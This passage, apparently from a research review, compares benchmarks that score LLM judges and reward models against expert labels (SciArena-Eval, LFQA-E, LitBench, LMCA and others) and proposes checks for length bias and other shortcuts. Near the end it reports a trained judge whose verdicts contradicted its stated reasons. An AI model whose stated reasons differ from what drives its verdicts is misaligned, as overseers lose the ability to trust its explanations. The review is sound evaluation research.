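The judges might agree with each other because the human labels are noisy, or because all the judges mark more strictly than people. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. But the human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers where the label could have been different.

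Combining judges helps less when they make the same errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always fail on the same items, the majority is still right only 70%. Rao and Callison-Burch found no combination that clearly beat the best single judge, which is a reason not to replace expert labels with a panel of LLM judges.

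### Reddit votes and debate speeches

Two benchmarks without subject experts help show what expert labels add. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built *LitBench* from votes on short stories in a Reddit creative writing forum. They paired stories written for the same prompt and kept a pair only if the votes differed clearly and the winner was the newer story, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

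The best reward models trained for the study, one scalar and one generative, each matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, matched 73%. Training on the right kind of label helped, as it did with the scientists' ratings.

The 78% may partly reflect the tastes of one forum, though. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the scalar reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The crowdworkers preferred the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. On five other writing benchmarks, made up largely of text by language models, the reward model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. A model trained on economists' preferences could have the same problem if its test pairs came from the same economists and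 the same kind of answer as its training data.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 language models as judges of 631 debate speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how well it worked as an opening speech in favour of the motion. Every speech on a topic argued for the same side, which limits the influence of the raters' own opinions.

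The larger judges ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual annotators as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But a high correlation was easier to achieve because the speeches ranged in quality from those of expert debaters to the output of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

The judges also gave lower scores than people did, mostly to the machine-made speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did. This difference could matter in training, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure it. Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test reward models, which they considered unsuitable for rating speeches one at a time.

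### Whether written reasons help a judge

Writing out its reasons might help a judge detect errors it would otherwise miss, or it might lead the judge to a bad choice. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns LLM judges given different instructions, not models trained differently.

Fein and colleagues found the clearest harm from having a reward model write a rationale before its verdict. They trained one generative reward model to output only the letter of the better story, and another to write a rationale first, using rationales by GPT-4.1 as examples. The first reached 78% accuracy and the second 72%. Larger versions of the second model did better, reaching 74%, but were still less accurate than the first.

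Fan and colleagues found that judges mostly did better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they gave only a verdict. On the English part of LFQA-E, all five judges in the comparison improved, by 0.3 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. On the Chinese part, two improved and three did worse.

The debate benchmark falls in between. Asking for a justification of one or two sentences slightly helped most of the larger judges but hurt some of the small ones. Part of the harm may not reflect worse judgement, because small models more often failed to give their score in the required format, and each unreadable reply counted as a score of −1. When Fan and colleagues told a small Qwen model that was already reasoning to mark its final answer clearly, its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 59.7%.

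When Hou and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step on SciArena, at least 84% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. A judge that changed its verdict on 16 of 100 pairs, 9 for the better and 7 for the worse, would become only 2 percentage points more accurate.

Results on SciArena-Eval suggest that longer reasoning helps modestly. GPT-5 scored 63.2% at high reasoning effort and 60.6% at medium effort. The reasoning model o4-mini also beat GPT-4.1 by 2.9 points, but the two models differ in other ways. Rao and Callison-Burch found that high effort did not make the judges' mistakes more varied. The LLM judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's most confident errors, about the same as before the effort was raised.

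Rationales most likely hurt on LitBench because the models were trained differently. A model that learns by imitating a rationale is penalised for every word it predicts badly, and the verdict is only a tiny part of the text. The rationales may also have been poor, since GPT-4.1, which wrote them, matched the votes on only 70.2% of pairs when used as a judge. The model that imitated them ended up close to that level.

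Reinforcement learning can reward a judge directly for its verdict. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a judge writes out its reasoning and then predicts which of two papers has more citations. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so training can reinforce any reasoning that leads to correct predictions. But this doesn't always work well. Of the three RM-R1 models tested on WritingPreferenceBench, which learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, one scored far above the LLM judges' average and another scored close to chance.

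The task may also matter, because a judge on LFQA-E can check an answer against the points in the reference, while a judge of stories has no such list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese questions also have references and the results on them were mixed.

Another possible cause is that the labels come from votes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories, they noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, so a rationale about imagery and structure could be sound criticism and still fail to predict the vote. Experts who compare policy answers may rely more on reasons that a model can write down, such as whether an answer accounts for the small number of companies that would trade permits.

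Researchers could separate these causes by training the same model on the same expert-labelled pairs in three ways: to give only a verdict, to imitate written rationales, and to reason freely with a reward for the right verdict. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Comparing the benchmarks

The table lists the best published result on each benchmark. An empty cell means that there is no comparable figure.

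| Benchmark | Who labelled | What was compared | Best model score | Human agreement | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena-Eval (Zhao and colleagues) | Researchers | Two answers with citations | 65.1% (o3) | 82% | 2025 |
| LFQA-E (Fan and colleagues) | Annotators with relevant training | Two answers, with a reference and a tie option | 62.5% (GPT-5) | κ about 0.65 | 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues' questions | Experts in seven fields | Two long answers | 74.2% (Qwen2.5-32B) | About 80% | Labels 2023, score 2026 |
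| *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | Scientists | Two items rated by the same scientist | 69% (trained Qwen3-14B) | 61% | 2026 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Trained annotators | Two pieces of writing | 81.8% (RM-R1, English) | | 2026 |
| Forum answers (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Several raters | One answer, scored by level | 71.7% (Decider) | 55.4% | 2026 |
| LitBench (Fein and colleagues) | Reddit voters | Two stories | 78% (trained models) | | 2026 |
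| Debate speeches (Sternlicht and colleagues) | 15 annotators per speech | One speech, scored from 1 to 5 | | | 2025 |

The raw accuracies don't show which benchmark is hardest or where models are closest to human judgement, because the benchmarks and the models' training differ. Guessing scores 50% on SciArena-Eval but less on LFQA-E, which allows ties. LitBench leaves out pairs with similar numbers of votes, while SciArena-Eval includes any pair on which a researcher picked a winner. Some of the best models were also trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, while others were not.

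The scientists' low agreement (61%) limits accuracy on their ratings to about 73% or less. With a best result of 69%, the trained model therefore achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over guessing. o3 achieved less than half of the possible improvement on SciArena-Eval, although its score was only 4 points lower. This comparison is approximate because 69% is the highest of six results and the 61% figure isn't specific to novelty in biology.

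A new benchmark's scores are easier to interpret if they are reported with the accuracy of random guessing, how often experts agree on the same pairs, and the accuracy of simple rules such as picking the longer answer. On the forum answers, for example, knowing who wrote each one was enough to match the judges, which the 71.7% alone doesn't show.

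## Whether the benchmarks test reasoning or recall

A reward model may agree with experts about which of two answers is better because it evaluates the arguments, because it recalls which claims are true, or because it favors longer answers. Contested questions have no correct answer to recall, but they rule out the second explanation only if the factual claims in both answers are equally accurate. Few benchmarks check this.

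### The argument for contested questions

The argument that contested questions test reasoning is that no memorized fact settles which policy or theory is right. If both answers also have their facts right, a judge can't choose between them by checking facts. A judge that reliably agrees with experts must therefore be considering the same things they do: whether each point is relevant, how well it supports the conclusion, and how much weight it deserves relative to the others.

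The first premise is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. In the carbon-price question, a country has to choose between a tax and tradable permits for 60 large plants, and no source records the right choice. But a model's training data probably includes the point that permit markets with few traders work badly, and the model may favour any answer that mentions it. Economists use the same knowledge but apply it to the case, whereas a model that only rewards familiar points would reach the same verdict whatever the number of plants.

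The second premise, that both answers have their facts right, is often false. Xu and colleagues' experts often mentioned factual accuracy when they explained their choices. Suppose that in 30 of 100 pairs, only the losing answer contains a factual error. A judge that spots all 30 errors and guesses on the other 70 pairs would score 65% on average, about what o3 scored on SciArena-Eval. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge weighed anything besides factual accuracy.

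The argument also holds only if nothing else about the answers predicts the experts' choice. Length predicted the attorneys' choices in JudgmentBench, and on a question where opinion is divided, an answer's conclusion can also predict which one experts choose.

### Rating critiques instead of answers

The dataset of conceptual arguments by Cooper and colleagues is the clearest attempt to measure the quality of an argument separately from its truth and its conclusion. It has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each of which defends a position in a field such as decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics or AI safety. The largest group of positions, 168, comes from books, and another 108 come from magazines, blogs and forums. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

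- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it makes one point or several independent ones.
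- **Overall:** how good it is, starting from centrality times strength and adjusting for the rest.

These scales rate a critique's correctness separately from its overall quality. For example, all four raters of the approval-voting critique gave it at least 0.96 for correctness but low overall scores. The critique correctly argues that voters still have to think strategically, but this weakens only part of the case for approval voting.

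The rubric also makes it harder to score well by recalling standard objections. In one example, a text claims only that the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. The critique that the single transferable vote tends to elect extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality, because the text never claimed the system was better overall. A judge would be wrong to reward that critique just because it is a well-known objection. A critique consisting only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism likewise gets 0 for strength, even if the claim is true.

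The dataset does less to prevent judges from relying on cues in the writing. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well "in meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences, but they report no test of this. They made some items harder by having models write many critiques and selecting ones on which their best LLM judges disagreed.

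### Two ways to score a judge

The first measure, a ranking loss, compares critiques of the same position. If the expert's overall ratings are r₁ for the better critique and r₂ for the worse one, the judge's loss on the pair is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge ranks them the same way} \\ (r_1 - r_2)/2 & \text{if the judge rates them equally} \\ r_1 - r_2 & \text{if the judge reverses them} \end{cases}$$

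If the expert's ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. The researchers average the losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

The second measure, a pointwise loss, compares the judge's ratings of one critique with the expert's. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the two, it is

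$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

If the expert rates the critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight, because the expert's other ratings of an unclear text may mean little. The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't separate them. For example, a critique showing that approval voting fails an unimportant test could be a weak attack on the whole case or a strong attack on a minor part of it.

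Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on a critique that wrongly claims the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument already contains an "ought". Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Their other scores matched, including a centrality of 1. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73, three times the model's average of 0.242.

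The ranking loss might not penalize this error at all. Cooper gave a perfect overall score to the rival critique that finds the "ought" in the argument's second premise. If Opus 4 had rated that critique 0.95, it would have ranked the two correctly and its ranking loss would have been zero. That might not matter to a developer who uses the ratings to choose between critiques, but it would matter to one who wants to know whether a critique is good.

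The pointwise loss has the opposite weakness, since it penalises a judge whose only fault is being too generous. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking loss than Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.118 against 0.143, but a higher pointwise loss, 0.375 against 0.318. Scoring schemes that penalise large errors more heavily can be even worse. When Cooper and colleagues squared the differences in overall ratings, only a few leading models beat a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

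### How the models did

GPT-5 had the lowest ranking loss, 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. With 856 pairs of critiques, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss is ±0.016, too wide to separate the top three. GPT-4o scored 0.146 and random ratings 0.173. Random ratings lose half the gap between the two critiques on average, so the average gap must be about 0.35. If each pair is weighted by its gap, GPT-5 therefore ranked about 77% of pairs correctly and GPT-4o about 58%.

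Each company's newer and larger models generally did better than its older and smaller ones, so the ability to judge philosophical arguments seems to improve along with other abilities. Cooper and colleagues had considered the possibility that training models to please users, or to avoid questioning accepted ideas, could instead make them worse at it.

Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it replies, made little difference. The researchers compared ten models with and without it, in some cases using two versions of the same model. The loss fell in six comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The largest change was 0.015, smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The researchers' best guess is that models learn extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to arguments without a checkable answer.

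The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended thinking wrote out some reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task. Other benchmarks also give mixed evidence on whether writing out reasoning helps. The researchers describe the Aunt Dahlia error as typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

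### A benchmark with one main rater

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking results use only her ratings. A judge's score therefore mostly measures how well it agrees with one person.

Other raters agreed with her more than the models did. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his pointwise loss against her first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.151 and 0.159, and GPT-5's was above 0.2 in both comparisons.

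The researchers also had four to six people rate each of 52 critiques separately and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. They told raters to change a score only for a reason about the argument, not because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and many turned out to be over what a text meant. On one critique, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion still largely agreed about its strength. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it addresses, but a single case is weak evidence.

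Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by force if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters' overall scores for it ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone who made the proposal would already have considered this objection. The raters also worked together on the dataset, so experts with different training might disagree with them more than they disagreed with each other.

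*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Cooper rated all but 16 of them. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a judge's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. This removes the penalty for being too generous. But because the correlation compares critiques across all positions, it may also raise the score of a judge that can tell the researchers' long critiques from weak machine-written ones.

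Current models still score below the estimated ceiling on LMCA, which is about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, 73.6, on a combined index that gives LMCA 60% of the weight. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, because it would need that much to reach 73.6 even with perfect scores on the index's other two tests.

One of those other tests, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Decision theory is also one of LMCA's main subjects. Models can therefore answer nearly all of a specialist's questions about a field and still judge arguments less well than specialists do. The comparison is rough because LMCA covers many other subjects and the two tests use different scales.

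### Questions the judge can't answer

When a question has a correct answer, a judge's agreement with experts may depend mostly on whether the judge can find that answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of the reference answers GPT-4 had written for them were wrong or badly reasoned.

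Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, shown in both orders. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: expert reference |
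|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge, all of them 2024 models, agreed with the experts less on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Giving the judges an expert's reference answer restored most of the agreement, which suggests that they mainly lacked the answer, though those questions may also be harder to judge. Current models would get more of the questions right but may have the same weakness on those they still get wrong.

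The reference answer has to be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement when marking single answers was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which experts had checked. Agreement fell to 0.21 when the researchers altered an expert's answer to make it wrong.

On this kind of question, a judge's agreement with experts is weak evidence of how it weighs arguments. The same is probably true of the mathematics items in RewardBench 2.

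Even on a contested question, which has no single correct answer, a judge may treat its own answer as the reference. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and marked against it, agreement on the questions it couldn't answer fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that favours a carbon tax and marks down every answer supporting permits makes a similar mistake, but this one is harder to detect because there is no answer key to check the judge's position against.

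### Replacing the reference answer

An expert could give the judge a list of considerations with no conclusion attached. For the carbon-price question, the list might include how few companies would trade permits, whether the country needs certainty about its total emissions, and how either policy affects exporters. An answer for either side could cover all of these. But a judge might tick them off without assessing how well the answer handles them, and would give no credit for a good point the expert hadn't thought of.

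Experts could also write one good reference answer for each defensible position. The judge would compare each answer with the reference that takes the same position, so an answer wouldn't lose marks for favoring a tax or permits. This requires experts who hold each position, and the judge would have no matching reference for an answer that takes a third position, such as a tax with a guaranteed limit on emissions.

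Rated examples come closest to a method someone has tried. To assess a new critique, Cooper and colleagues give a judge the rubric and three other critiques of the same position, along with the experts' ratings. They report that the judge's ratings are then fairly accurate, though they give no figure. The examples show the judge how strict to be and which objections matter for that position, without revealing whether the position is right.

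Consistency checks can expose some errors without a reference answer. The third test in the combined index checks whether a model's stated probabilities or preferences on contested matters are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to both be true than either one alone. A benchmark of paired answers could similarly check that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. However, a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass, so passing wouldn't establish good judgement.

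Lists, model answers and rated examples give the judge information it would otherwise have to work out itself. This help is useful for training, where the aim is an accurate score. To test the judge's own reasoning, a benchmark could report accuracy with and without the help. A large improvement with the help would suggest that the judge could follow the argument but hadn't identified what mattered on its own.

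### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared model judges' reasons for preferring an answer with people's reasons. They used GPT-5 to break the written explanations in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, into separate, specific reasons, and kept items with three to seven of them. Each judge had to choose an answer and list its five main reasons, which another model then matched with the human reasons.

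Each reason could match at most one on the other list, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. A match earned between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the two reasons agreed. If S is the highest total that any such matching gives for an item, and H is the number of human reasons, then the judge's *rationale consistency* over N items is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In one item, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, including the idea of playing in advance. The human annotator judged answer B better overall but noted four faults. Answer A leaves out the name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified three of the four faults and scored 0.75. o3-mini identified none of them. It praised B's emoji and labels, and credited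 B for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters in either answer.

Across the benchmark, o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was nearly 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Replacing the model that did the matching barely changed the scores.

Wang and colleagues found that training a Qwen judge only to pick the right answer made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They rewarded a second version only when its verdict was right, and gave it a larger reward the better its reasons matched the human ones. That version's consistency reached 0.37, and it also chose correctly more often on two other benchmarks.

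On creative writing, however, the second version's consistency rose by only 0.014. It may have learned more about which reasons HelpSteer3's annotators usually give than about how to find good reasons in general. A language model trained with the second version still scored 69% on an automated test of creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained with the first.

A low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because two experts can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. The score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would also give. A judge limited to five reasons also can't match every reason on a list of six or seven.

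A high score also does not prove that a judge's stated reasons produced its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A judge can evidently learn to list the right reasons while basing its verdict on something else.

### Checks a benchmark can run

**Predicting the label from length** takes minutes and has been done for several benchmarks. Always picking the longer answer predicts the labels from Xu and colleagues' experts fairly well, but it does poorly on LFQA-E. LMCA needs this check more than most because its creators warn about style, and the loosely matched pairs in WritingPreferenceBench need it too. A more thorough check would also test whether formatting, or whether a person or a model wrote the text, predicts the label.

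One test is to hide the question from the judge. If a judge sees only the two answers and still agrees with the experts well above half the time, the benchmark rewards something other than how well each answer meets the question. For LMCA, the builder would hide the position and show only the critique. Nobody can judge how central an objection is without knowing what it objects to, so a judge whose ratings still matched the experts' would have to be using the critiques' style or general plausibility. The papers on SciArena-Eval, LFQA-E and the rated critiques do not appear to report such a test.

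Long answers often reveal the question, so hiding the question is a less informative test. Changing the question while keeping the same answers is a stricter one. RMGAP does this for style, using requests that suit different answers. To test reasoning, a benchmark's builder would change a fact that matters, such as the number of plants, and ask experts which answer is now better.

Swapping the conclusions shows whether a judge favours one side. Some pairs set a good argument for a tax against a bad one for permits, and others set a good argument for permits against a bad one for a tax. A judge that is right on 85% of the first kind and 55% of the second has a respectable average of 70%, but the 30-point gap shows that it favours taxes. Same-side pairs, such as those of Toledo and colleagues, can't reveal this bias. None of the expert-labelled benchmarks of long answers described earlier appears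 to include the swap.

One test would have an expert fix every wrong date, figure and citation in both answers, and other experts label the corrected pair again. If a judge's accuracy falls much more than the experts' agreement with each other, the judge was relying on the errors. It is hard to decide what counts as a fact, though. Correcting the date of a study leaves an argument unchanged, but correcting the claim that permits alone raise exporters' costs removes the flaw that made the argument bad, so the expert should leave that kind of mistake in place.

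There seems to be no prominent published version of this check either, but LMCA's ratings make it easy to approximate. Anyone with access to them could keep only the pairs in which both critiques score at least 0.95 for correctness, then see whether judges still rank the critiques in each pair as the experts do.

Wang and colleagues have shown that comparing reasons is practical for general requests and creative writing. For contested questions, experts would have to write down their reasons, as Xu and colleagues' experts did. Preferably, several experts would do this for each pair, so that a judge could get credit for a reason that any of them gave.
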